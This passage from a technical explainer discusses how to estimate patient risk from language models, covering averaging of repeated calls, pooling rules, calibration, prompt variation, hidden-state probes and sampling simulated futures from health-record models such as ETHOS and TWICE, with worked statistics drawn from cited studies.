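$$\mathrm{E}[(\bar p - r)^2] = (m - r)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If $m$ is off by 5 points, the typical error is 7.5 points with one call, 5.6 with five, 5.3 with ten and 5.0 with a hundred.

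Across many patients, a shared error shows up as a correlation between repeated answers' errors. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose the model's average is typically 5 points off, too high for some patients and too low for others, and each call adds 5.7 points of random noise. The correlation is then 25/57, or 0.44. Five calls are equivalent to 1.8 independent estimates, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. If the model also overestimated everyone's risk by the same amount, that error would be in addition to the errors counted here.

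A medical experiment shows how large the shared part can be. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, took five short cases from a national survey of 553 clinicians and gave each to GPT-4 100 times at a temperature of 1. The cases had reference answers based on research. These are the estimated probabilities of disease after a positive test, as medians, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets:

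| Case | Reference | GPT-4, 100 runs | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% (92–95) | 95% (90–100) |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 8% (7–8) | 50% (30–80) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 69% (65–70) | 70% (50–90) |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% (90–95) | 80% (30–95) |
| Abstract statistics question | 2% | 2% (2–2) | 95% (95–100) |

In the urinary case, a spread that narrow implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for the average of 100 runs, but the median was more than 80 points too high. The question presented the case as an infection, when the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this. GPT-4's estimates didn't account for it, probably because the model relied on the label, and another 100 runs would have had the same error.

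The spread of GPT-4's answers didn't reveal the error either. They clustered as tightly around a terrible estimate for the urinary infection as around a good one for breast cancer. The clinicians disagreed much more about the urinary case, where at least a quarter of them gave 30% or less. Their median was still far too high, but their disagreement was a sign that something was wrong.

Pooling answers can also change which forecaster looks more accurate. Before the urine test, the reference was 0 to 1%, and the clinicians' median of 20% was closer to it than GPT-4's median of 26%. But individual clinicians' answers were more scattered, so the average clinician was off by 32 points, compared with 26 for the average GPT-4 run.

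Rodman and colleagues used a simple prompt and a 2023 model, and asked about present disease. Newer models may well avoid the mistake in the urinary case, but averaging more samples still wouldn't remove any errors they make every time.

### When repeated runs disagree

Other medical studies found much more disagreement between runs. Heston and Lewis (2023), in *ChatGPT Provides Inconsistent Risk-Stratification of Patients With Atraumatic Chest Pain*, uploaded the same files of simulated patients to ChatGPT-4 in five fresh chats and had it score each patient's risk of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

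One file held 10,000 cases built from the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score, a standard checklist for such patients. ChatGPT's scores correlated with TIMI at 0.898 overall but differed from it 45% of the time. The correlation between scores from any two chats ranged from 0.815 to 0.958. On another file, with 44 items from each patient's history and examination, the correlation between chats was only 0.605.

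If 0.605 is typical of two runs, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two separate averages of $n$ runs each:

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores, not between their errors. Two averages of five runs each would have a correlation of 0.88, and reaching 0.95 would take 13 runs per average. This supports using more than five calls when the description is long and the model has no familiar checklist to follow.

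The disagreement came from an unusual procedure, though. In each chat, ChatGPT gave every item a weight and then scored the whole file with those weights. The five runs were therefore five formulas, and a strange weight in one affected thousands of patients. With a separate call for each patient, this noise would partly cancel in averages over the whole group. The patients were also invented, so the study can measure agreement with TIMI but not with actual patient outcomes.

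Li (2026) compared predictions with real outcomes for 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis. The study ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the patients' records and asked it to predict their condition six months later. On a scale of pain, stiffness and function, the three runs were off by 5.92 to 6.58 points on average. A doctor was off by 3.86 points, and a rule that predicted no change from the first visit was off by 5.43, less than any of the three runs.

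In this study, the intraclass correlations between runs, which compare the variation between patients with the variation between runs, were 0.982 and 0.965 for the two sets of scores. The runs agreed exactly for only 31.5% of patients on one set and 6.3% on the other, which is possible when patients differ a lot and the runs differ by a point or two. With correlations this high, averaging the three runs would remove little noise. Most of the gap between the model and the doctor must come from errors that the runs share.

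### Mean, median or log odds

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, calls the plain average of probabilities the linear opinion pool, which is its usual name, and also describes it as a mixture. Thinking of it as a mixture helps show why averaging makes sense. If you pick one of the five answers about the woman at random and then draw an outcome from it, the chance of drawing "died" is the mean of the five probabilities, 11%.

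The median takes the middle answer instead, and a trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest before averaging. Another rule averages the log odds and converts the result back:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The average log odds of the five answers are −2.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.100. The table compares the rules and shows how their results would change if the model mistakenly wrote 0.90 instead of 0.10 in the last answer.

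| Rule | Five answers | With the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Mean without the lowest and highest | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Average log odds | 10.0% | 21.2% |

The median is least affected by occasional errors, but it also discards real warnings. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 5% in six of ten answers, 10% in three and 30% in one, the mean is 9% and the median is 5%. If the reasoning behind the 30% answer identified a genuine danger, the median does not reflect it. Reading the outlying answers by hand, or having a program flag them, seems better than relying on the pooling rule to handle them.

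Averaging log odds has a different weakness. A single answer that puts the probability of death at 0 has log odds of minus infinity, which makes the pooled risk 0 whatever the other answers were. Language models do sometimes write 0%, so a program that averages log odds has to replace each 0 with a small value, and the choice of that value can affect the result.

The mean is also the easiest rule to use with several outcomes, because the averaged probabilities still add to 1. Medians don't always add to 1, although they do for the woman (0.65, 0.25 and 0.10). The equivalent of the log-odds rule for three outcomes multiplies each outcome's probabilities across the five samples, takes the fifth root and rescales the results to add to 1. It gives 10.1% for death, compared with 10.0% from the two-outcome rule, so the estimate depends slightly on whether the prompt separates readmission from recovery.

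An exact guarantee favours the mean when the measure is the Brier score. For any outcome $y$, coded 0 or 1,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the mean never scores worse than the individual answers do on average. If the woman survives, the five answers score 0.0147 on average and their mean scores 0.0121. If she dies, the scores are 0.7947 and 0.7921. The difference is 0.0026 in both cases because it depends only on how much the answers disagree.

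This guarantee is modest, because it holds even for badly biased answers and the mean can still score worse than the best answer, which would be the 5% if she lives. An improvement of 0.0026 is welcome but small compared with the score of about 0.074 from giving every laparotomy patient the average risk of 8.1%. Averaging gains almost nothing when a model writes nearly the same number every time.

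The mean is the best default for combining stated distributions, as long as the replies are checked for slips. When there are too many replies to check, the trimmed mean is a reasonable compromise.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce estimates that are too close to the overall average risk. Suppose half of all patients are frail, half have an abnormal blood result, and the two are unrelated. The risk of death is 2% with neither, 10% with one and 18% with both. One doctor knows only about frailty and estimates a 14% risk for frail patients and 6% for the others. A second doctor knows only the blood result and estimates 14% for patients with an abnormal result and 6% for the others. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 14% for patients with both problems, whose risk is 18%, and 6% for patients with neither, whose risk is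 2%.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this always happens. Any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ is itself uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the overall rate. For an equal average of two forecasts $p$ and $q$, the argument is short. If both are calibrated, then $\mathrm{E}[yp] = \mathrm{E}[p^2]$ and $\mathrm{E}[yq] = \mathrm{E}[q^2]$. Writing $a$ for their average, some algebra gives

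$$\mathrm{E}[ya] - \mathrm{E}[a^2] = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{E}[(p-q)^2]$$

The left side would be zero if $a$ were calibrated, but the right side is positive whenever the forecasts differ, so outcomes change more steeply than the average does. In the example with two doctors, the true risk rises two points for each one-point rise in the average.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tendency for forecasts of quantities, where the average becomes more underconfident as the forecasters disagree more. Its remedy is to drop the most extreme forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* cites an older survey that found almost unanimous support for combining predictions. Combining can thus improve accuracy and still leave information unused.

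The theorem probably doesn't apply to repeated calls with one prompt. The two doctors disagreed because they knew different things, but every call uses the same description, and the answers differ by chance. Each answer is the model's long-run average plus noise. If that average is calibrated, the noise makes single answers overconfident, and averaging several answers reduces the overconfidence. Suppose the long-run averages vary between patients with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the noise in each call has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. When two patients' stated risks from single calls differ by 10 points, their true risks differ by only 6.7 points on average. If each stated risk is the average of five calls, the true difference is 9.1 points, and with ten calls it is 9.5.

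Averaging can also help when the individual answers are overconfident for other reasons. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) found in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to spread forecasts out, and they use this to explain why it works well on forecasts that are too narrow. If an overconfident language model gives a patient a 2% risk in one call and 40% in the next, the average is a more moderate 21%. This works only if the answers vary. If the model gives 2% every time, the average is just as overconfident as each answer.

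Extremizing is meant to restore what averaging loses when forecasts do draw on different information. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a method by Satopää and colleagues that multiplies the average log odds by a factor $a$, fitted to earlier forecasts. It reports that the method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and several more elaborate rules, even though the real forecasts violated its statistical assumptions.

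Borrowing such a factor for surgical patients would be a bad idea. With $a = 1.5$, the woman's 10.0% becomes 3.6%, which is below the high-risk threshold. The method pushes probabilities away from 50%, so it lowers her estimated risk even though the model rated her as more likely to die than the average patient. Pushing away from the average risk of 8.1% instead would give about 11.2%. If the answers all come from repeating one prompt, there is no unused information for either version to restore.

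Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers. The curve can make forecasts more or less extreme. Gneiting and Ranjan tried this and other pools on stock returns and on temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. Fitting the curve requires known outcomes, so for patients it should be treated as part of recalibration.

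### Changing the prompt between calls

Repeating one prompt can't average out the effect of its wording. Suppose different wordings would shift the model's average by a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and calls with the same wording vary by $\sigma_c$. With $k$ wordings and $r$ calls for each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{kr}$$

If the standard deviations between wordings and between repeated calls are both 4 points, averaging ten calls with one wording leaves an error of 4.2 points, while averaging one call from each of ten wordings leaves 1.8. By this measure, changing the wording on every call is always at least as good as reusing wordings, provided that they all ask for the same thing. "Dead by day 30" and "dies in hospital" are different questions, so averaging their answers would be a mistake.

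The survey experiments by Jang, Kim and Lee offer some support. For each simulated person, their program picked one of 36 versions of the prompt, which differed in option order, phrasing and layout. Over all 100 questions, this reduced the distance between the simulated answers and real people's answers from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls.

Almost any added variety would help answers that had collapsed onto one option, so the researchers checked whether the new variation was meaningful, and it seems to have been. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model stated fell from 0.51 to 0.29. But GPT-4o's stated distributions were still much more accurate, so varying the prompt only partly fixes sampled answers. There is good reason to vary the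 prompt for stated distributions too, but no comparable test of it.

New wording also has to change the part of the prompt that causes the error. In Rodman and colleagues' urinary case, 100 paraphrases that all mentioned a urinary tract infection would probably have produced similar answers. A version that described only the findings might have produced a different answer.

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) also uses rewording, but to help build an ordinary statistical model. A language model rewrites two parts of a prompt ten times each, which gives 100 combinations. Each combination is used to get a guess at how strongly a feature, such as a person's activity at home, affects the outcome. The guess is a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for the feature's coefficient. The method mixes the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior, a starting belief that is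 then updated with patient data.

Mixing keeps the disagreement between wordings. With equal weights, the variance of the mixture is the average of the $\sigma_k^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_k$. If one wording gives a coefficient of 0.5 and another gives 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mixture has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Patient data can then easily outweigh it. Averaging death risks loses the disagreement, since five answers of 11% and five scattered answers that average 11% produce the same pooled risk. The spread is therefore worth storing with the average.

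Capstick and colleagues tested the method on five clinical datasets. One was a private dataset of 78 people with dementia, with 371 days on which clinicians had confirmed or ruled out a urinary infection. With the language model's guesses as priors, the predictive model needed about 15 labelled days to reach an accuracy that it otherwise reached 220 days later. The language model answers 100 prompts per task, not per patient, so the method takes very little compute. The comparison was with a prior that carried almost no information, so it shows that the guesses were useful, but not that 100 different wordings were better than one wording repeated 100 times. The priors also changed less and less as the researchers added descriptions.

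Using several models adds more variety, because their training differs as well. The top entry in a late-2024 forecasting contest for AI systems on the website Metaculus combined three GPT-4o runs with five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. The win doesn't show how much the pooling contributed. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors overlap. But they may still differ enough for the underconfidence theorem to matter, so a pool of several models needs its own calibration check.

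### Many random answers or one at temperature 0

A simpler alternative is to set the temperature to 0 and ask once. No study seems to have compared this with averaging the model's stated distributions for patient risk, but two studies make similar comparisons for other quantities.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested how well Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, predicts the next number in artificial series. The mean squared error was 0.0668 when the model chose the likeliest token at each step, 0.0555 for the mean of 100 randomly sampled answers, and 0.0553 for their median. Averaging cut the error by about 17%, and using the median instead of the mean made almost no difference.

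One reason to expect this is that choosing the likeliest digit at each step tends to produce a typical number, whereas the average of the possible numbers minimizes expected squared error. For the patient whose risk the model usually puts at 5% but sometimes at 10% or 30%, a temperature of 0 would give 5%, while averaging would give 9%. Whether 9% is more accurate depends on how informative the model's less likely answers are, and they evidently were informative for the number series.

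The second study found a smaller benefit. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o how strongly people's answers to pairs of questionnaire statements go together. For 249 pairs, they compared the median of 30 runs at a temperature of 1 with the median of three runs at 0. The two performed about equally on most measures, but the 30-run predictions correlated better with the real values. On that measure, GPT-4o was no longer clearly worse than a specialised model trained on personality data. Temperature and the number of runs changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

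Its figures on consistency are more useful. The reliability of a single run was 0.874 at a temperature of 0 and 0.826 at 1, so one answer at 0 was only slightly more repeatable than one at 1. A temperature of 0 should make answers identical, but GPT-4o's still varied. Schoenegger and colleagues attribute this to the way its service probably processes requests in batches. The reliability of a median is harder to calculate exactly, but the reliability of an average was 0.954 with three runs at 0 and 0.993 with 30 runs at 1. By the formula for $R_n$, five runs at 1 would reach 0.96 and ten would reach 0.98, so going from ten runs to 30 would add little.

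### Reading the spread without sampling

If repeated calls are too slow or expensive, most of them may be avoidable. Before a language model writes a number, it turns the prompt into long lists of internal values called hidden states. Piskorz and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these values how the model's answers would be distributed over many samples.

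They collected the hidden states at the end of each number series from the last eight layers of Llama 2 7B, and sampled 100 answers per series as training targets. Numbers that range from fractions to thousands are hard to learn directly, so the probe has two parts. One predicts the order of magnitude and was right more than 90% of the time. The other predicts the value on that scale.

A second probe predicts quantiles, the values that a given share of the answers fall below. For a quantile level $\tau$, a prediction $q$ and a sampled answer $y$, its training penalty is

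$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the penalty per unit of error is 19 times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high, so the total penalty is smallest when 95% of the answers fall below $q$. The range between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles should therefore contain 90% of the model's answers. On artificial series, it contained about 91%.

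The probe for the mean was as accurate at predicting the next number as an average of 20 to 25 sampled answers, and it needs only one pass through the prompt. A hospital could similarly sample the model's stated risks for a few thousand past patients, train the probe on those, and use it to estimate an average and a spread for each new patient.

It isn't clear how well this would carry over. When probes were trained on part of a collection of real series, such as birth counts and air passenger numbers, their 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's answers on held-out series from the same sources. The share fell to 82.1% on sources not used in training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. A change in how doctors write their notes might have a similar effect. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and each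 new model needs its own probe. If the model normally reasons before it answers, a probe that uses only the prompt would probably miss the variation that comes from the reasoning.

The probe is trained to predict the model's answers, so even a perfect probe would reproduce the model's mistakes. A hospital that knows what happened to those few thousand patients could instead train a similar network on their outcomes and compare the two on patients left out of both training sets.

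## Sampling simulated patient futures

Counting sampled outcomes is much better justified for models trained only on health records than for chatbots. These models learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, without the instruction tuning that makes chat models repeat the most likely answer. If the 74-year-old woman dies in 11 of 100 simulated futures, 11% is a fair estimate of the risk the model assigns to her. How close this is to her actual risk depends on how well the model has learned. The results so far are encouraging, but most come from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

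### From a record to a risk

Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, describe a model called ETHOS. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a database of nearly 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Getting a risk from a model like this takes four steps:

1. Turn each record into tokens. ETHOS has 4,495 of them, and they stand for medical events instead of pieces of words. A blood test becomes one token for the test and another for the tenth of all results into which its value falls. A complicated event can take seven tokens, and 19 special tokens mark how much time passes between events. The ten value tokens also encode age, digit by digit. A patient of 46 is "Q5 Q7", so the woman of 74 would be "Q8 Q5".

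2. Train the model to predict each token from the ones before it.

3. Sample futures. The model continues the patient's record token by token, at a temperature of 1, until the outcome occurs or the simulated time runs out.

4. Count the futures that contain the outcome. If there are $M$ of them among $N$, the estimated risk is $M/N$.

The same simulated futures can be used to estimate the chances of many outcomes, such as the patient needing intensive care or staying longer than ten days. The estimates are consistent with each other, because a patient who dies on day 8 of a simulated stay can't still be in hospital on day 10.

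But a simulated future can include only events that the hospital records. If the woman was readmitted to a different hospital after her operation, the first hospital's database might not show it, and a model trained on that database would underestimate her risk of readmission.

### What the count estimates

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model generates a particular future $x$, and let $A$ be the set of futures in which the patient dies. The model's own probability of death is then

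$$\Pr(A) = \sum_{x \in A} p(x)$$

There are far too many possible futures to add up, so Renc and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling:

$$\hat{\Pr}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x^{(i)} \in A)$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 if future $i$ contains the death and 0 otherwise. Each sampled future contains the death with probability $\Pr(A)$, so every term has expected value $\Pr(A)$, and so does their average. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any $N$, and it converges on $\Pr(A)$ as $N$ grows. Renc and colleagues call this limit "the true probability", but it is the probability under the model, which can differ from the patient's actual risk if the model is badly trained.

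We can hope that $\Pr(A)$ is close to the patient's risk because the model is trained to minimise the cross-entropy of each next token. If 3% of patients with a certain history go to intensive care next, the cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that event a probability of 3%. A model that gave the right probabilities at every step would also give the right probability for every whole future, since that is the product of the probabilities at each step. In practice many histories are nearly unique, so the model has to generalise from similar patients and will make errors.

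The software can also differ from what the proof assumes. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reproduced ETHOS in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* and found that its code leaves dropout on while it samples futures. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and programmers normally disable it afterwards. With dropout on, the count estimates the average probability over many slightly different networks instead of the full network's probability, though that average isn't necessarily worse.

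### How well simulated risks match outcomes

Renc and colleagues tested ETHOS on the 10% of patients they had kept out of training, simulating at least 100 futures for each prediction. The table compares ETHOS's Brier scores for predictions made at admission with the scores from giving every patient the average risk.

| Outcome | Frequency | ETHOS | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.9% | 0.014 | 0.018 |
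| Intensive care | 15.4% | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| Stay of more than 10 days | 9.0% | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| Any of these | 20.4% | 0.090 | 0.162 |

ETHOS beats the simple rule on all four outcomes. Renc and colleagues go too far in calling any Brier score below 0.05 "excellent" calibration, because the simple rule also scores below 0.05 for death in hospital, even though it gives every patient the same risk. Their calibration curves are better evidence. The curves stay close to the ideal line for most outcomes, but for hospital admission from the emergency department they depart from it at higher predicted risks.

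In January 2026, Akagi, Seki and colleagues in Tokyo reported a larger test in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*. They trained a simulator on one hospital's records up to 2022 and tested it on 7,907 new patients admitted in 2023. They simulated 256 futures from each of 103,579 starting points, which were set at noon on each day of a patient's stay, up to day 30. The eight outcomes included death, discharge, transfusions and abnormal blood results, over periods of one to seven days. Without any recalibration, the simulator predicted close to the number of events that occurred for every outcome and period, though it slightly overestimated the number of abnormal blood results.

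Matching totals are a fairly weak test, since a model that gives everyone the average risk can pass it, but the calibration curves for the seven-day predictions were also close to ideal. The result for death needs the most caution because only 102 of the 12,606 admissions ended in death, and with daily starting points, many of the same patients are counted repeatedly.

The most demanding comparison is with models that learn each outcome directly. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained a simulator on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They sampled 50 futures for each of 8,995 test stays, starting 24 hours after the patient entered intensive care, and used them to predict 19 outcomes. For comparison, they trained 144 setups of conventional models on the same outcomes and picked the one that did best on separate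 patients. These are the averages over the 19 outcomes:

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWICE | 0.836 | 0.0892 | 0.030 |
| Best conventional setup | 0.834 | 0.0889 | 0.012 |

TWICE generally ranked patients as well as the conventional models did, even though it never trained on the outcomes as such. Its probabilities were less well calibrated. Part of the gap may come from estimating each risk from only 50 simulated futures, since chance alone moves an estimate of a 10% risk by about 4 points and so spreads the estimates too widely. TWICE was also worse at ranking patients by their risk of death, with an AUROC of 0.900 for death in intensive care against 0.924 for the conventional model, which is the better choice for that risk alone.

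### Why TWICE samples at a temperature of 1

Lyu and colleagues chose the temperature by how closely the generated records resembled real ones, deliberately not by AUROC. This makes sense because a temperature that doubled every patient's estimated risk of death would leave the AUROC unchanged. The same 50 futures are also used to estimate all 19 outcomes, so tuning the temperature for one outcome could distort the estimates for the others.

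At a temperature of 1, the generated records were realistic overall. Of 2,697 kinds of event, only 16 occurred at a detectably different rate in the simulated next 24 hours than in the real ones. But the records were less accurate in some situations. Lyu and colleagues looked at six drugs that doctors often order after a high potassium, low glucose or low blood pressure reading, and four of them appeared in the simulated futures only 0.4 to 0.5 times as often as doctors ordered them.

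### Long and unfinished futures

Every simulated event becomes part of the history behind the next one, so small errors can add up. Suppose a patient's true chance of starting on a ventilator is 1.25% in each half-day, and the model estimates 2%. After one day, the simulated risk is 4.0% instead of 2.5%. After 14 days, it is 43% instead of 30%. The error can be even larger in practice, because a patient who wrongly starts on a ventilator in the simulation then has a sicker-looking record, which affects the events simulated after it.

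Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, found errors of about this size. They trained their model on MIMIC-IV. When they read risks from patients' recorded histories and recalibrated them, the median calibration slope across 24 combinations of outcome and period was 0.988. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together.

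Li and colleagues then simulated 14 days for each of 670 patients, 16 times per patient. Breathing support started in 44.2% of the simulations, compared with 29.7% of real cases, and circulatory support in 42.7%, compared with 27.3%. The simulations had too few deaths in intensive care, at 5.3% compared with 7.6%. The average length of stay was nearly right, at 2.9 days instead of 2.8, so a planner who checked only bed use would have missed these errors. They also report that the differences between simulated and real patients grew gradually as the simulations went on.

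The Tokyo simulator had no obvious drift over seven days, so drift isn't inevitable over a week. But a good result at 24 hours or seven days is only weak evidence that a simulator can estimate the 30-day risk of death well.

Long futures may also fail to finish. TWICE stops a future after 8,192 tokens, and 28.5% of its futures reached this limit. For each outcome it then counts only the futures that settle the question:

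$$\hat p = \frac{\text{futures with the event}}{\text{futures that settle whether it happens}}$$

Suppose we simulate 50 futures for a patient. The patient dies in hospital in 4, goes home in 31 and is still in hospital in 15 when the simulation reaches its token limit. The formula gives a risk of 4/35, or 11.4%. If the patient would have survived in all 15 unfinished futures, the right answer is 8%, and if the patient would have died in five of them, it is 18%. The formula is accurate only if unfinished futures would end in death about as often as finished ones. They probably wouldn't, because the finished futures are those in which the patient dies or goes home soon.

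Doubling the length limit for each simulated future from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens raised the share of TWICE's futures that showed whether the patient died in hospital from 58% to 70%, and raised its AUROC for that outcome by 0.032. For outcomes within two days, at least 91% of futures were conclusive even with the lower limit. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the limit is part of the estimator, so anyone predicting a distant outcome should set it high enough for nearly every future to finish.

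### Rare outcomes

Counting outcomes across simulated futures works badly for rare events, even with a perfect model. Solo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. They compare an average patient with one at ten times the risk (one in 1,000), using 100 simulated futures for each.

The chance that the high-risk patient has at least one future with the event is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. For the average patient it is $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, or 1.0%. Adding up every way in which the high-risk patient can have the larger count gives

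$$\sum_{k=0}^{100} P(K_{\text{average}} = k)\, P(K_{\text{high}} > k) \approx 0.0943$$

The high-risk patient therefore scores higher only about 9% of the time. In nearly 90% of comparisons, both patients have a count of zero and so the same estimated risk. A 95% chance of seeing the event at least once in the high-risk patient would require about 3,000 futures.

This matters for conditions like a tear in the wall of the aorta, a rare but potentially fatal cause of chest pain. A doctor may well order a scan if the risk is one in 1,000 but not if it is one in 10,000.

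### Using the probabilities along the way

Counting the simulated futures in which the patient dies discards most of what the model has computed. At every step of a simulated future, the model assigns a probability to death, even if the program then draws another event. Solo and colleagues propose two estimators that use these probabilities.

SCOPE adds up the outcome's probability at each step until the outcome occurs or the future ends. Suppose a future has four steps, at which death has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and the patient survives. Counting deaths gives 0 for this future, but SCOPE gives 0.11. If the program had drawn death at the third step, the count would be 1 and SCOPE would give 0.08. The final estimate is the average over all the futures.

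REACH removes death from the possible draws, so that every future runs to its end, and keeps track of the probability that death would have had at each step. It then works out the chance of dying at least once along the way:

$$R = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

For the same four steps, this is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97), or 10.6%.

Both estimators are unbiased for the model's own probability. For example, if a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, up to three times, the probability of heads is 7/8, or 0.875. SCOPE adds 0.5 for each toss, so it gives 0.5 half the time, 1.0 a quarter of the time and 1.5 the remaining quarter, which averages to 0.875. REACH gives $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$ every time.

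In the coin example, SCOPE can produce values above 1, and cutting them off at 1 would make it biased. Its variance is 0.172, higher than the 0.109 of a simple count. SCOPE tends to do well for rare outcomes, where the sums are usually small, but this isn't guaranteed. Solo and colleagues proved that REACH never has a higher variance than either SCOPE or a count. But REACH needs extra computation for each outcome, because any future that contained the event has to restart from just before it. This adds little computation when the event is rare.

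In their reproduction of ETHOS, either method ranked patients by risk of death in hospital as well with about ten futures as counting deaths did with 100. With a single future, either method did better than counting did with 40. They also trained a new model and tested it on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and ten at the University of Chicago. The methods typically reduced the number of generated tokens by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4, and by a factor of more than 80 for the rarest outcomes.

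The methods saved nothing for admission to intensive care in MIMIC-IV. Solo and colleagues explain that earlier events in the record usually signal this decision. By the time the model reaches it, the probability of admission is already close to 0 or 1, so using that probability is hardly different from counting admissions. Both methods also require a single token for the outcome, and they reach the model's estimate faster without correcting its errors.

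### Whether a simulated share is a clinical risk

In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah object to treating these shares as predictions. "Zero-shot" means the model had no training for the specific task. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the reported risk is 60%, but this number describes patterns in simulated records and may not match what happens to patients. Doctors who treat it as a patient's actual risk could overtreat some patients and miss others who are in danger.

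The article separates simulation from prediction a little too sharply, since an ordinary risk formula also turns old records into a number, but the two are fitted differently. Fitting a standard logistic regression to deaths makes its average predicted risk equal the death rate in the training data. A simulator's risk of death comes from thousands of small predictions, and nothing forces its average to match that rate. TWICE's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 12% above the rate in its training data.

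Experiments with treatments also support the objection. Lyu and colleagues inserted treatment orders into the records of patients with high potassium and measured the simulated chance that the next potassium result would be below 5.5 mmol/L. Inserting an insulin order raised this chance by 1.8 points, as expected, but inserting potassium chloride also raised it, by 1.3 points, even though the drug adds potassium. This is probably because doctors choose treatments partly on information missing from the record, so the model learns how orders relate to the patient's condition as well as what the drug does. Its simulated futures can therefore be useful forecasts under usual care but unreliable for predicting the effects of changing that care.

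Stanford HAI proposes five checks, which existing simulators meet to very different degrees:

1. Report performance separately for rare and common events. An average over many outcomes can hide failures on the rare ones.

2. Check calibration. The studies above did this, with mostly good results over short periods.

3. Report how often the model fails to complete a timeline. Akagi and colleagues had to exclude only two of their 26.5 million futures, while more than a quarter of TWICE's reached the token limit.

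4. Look for shortcuts, such as relying on administrative codes instead of the patient's condition. For one patient, TWICE's predicted risk of needing a ventilator jumped to 86% about two hours before staff recorded one. Lyu and colleagues note that the care may already have begun.

5. Test the model on a very different group of patients without retraining it. ETHOS, the Tokyo simulator and TWICE all lack this test, and Renc and colleagues warn that ETHOS may need retraining before another hospital can use it.

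The fifth check is probably the most important for a hospital that wants to use someone else's simulator, because the model learns how local clinicians test, treat and keep records, as well as how disease progresses.

### What carries over to chat models

The proof that $M/N$ is unbiased applies to any model that samples from its own probabilities, including a chatbot at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. Unfinished answers need the same care as unfinished simulated futures. Rare events are also still a problem, because a hundred single-outcome draws from a chat model can't distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. A stated distribution can at least express the difference in one call.

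The idea behind REACH also applies to chat models that reason and then name an outcome in one token. A program can average the probabilities of the outcome tokens over many samples of reasoning instead of counting the chosen outcomes. This can't increase the variance, but it will rarely reduce it much, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model names it, much as earlier events determine an admission to intensive care.

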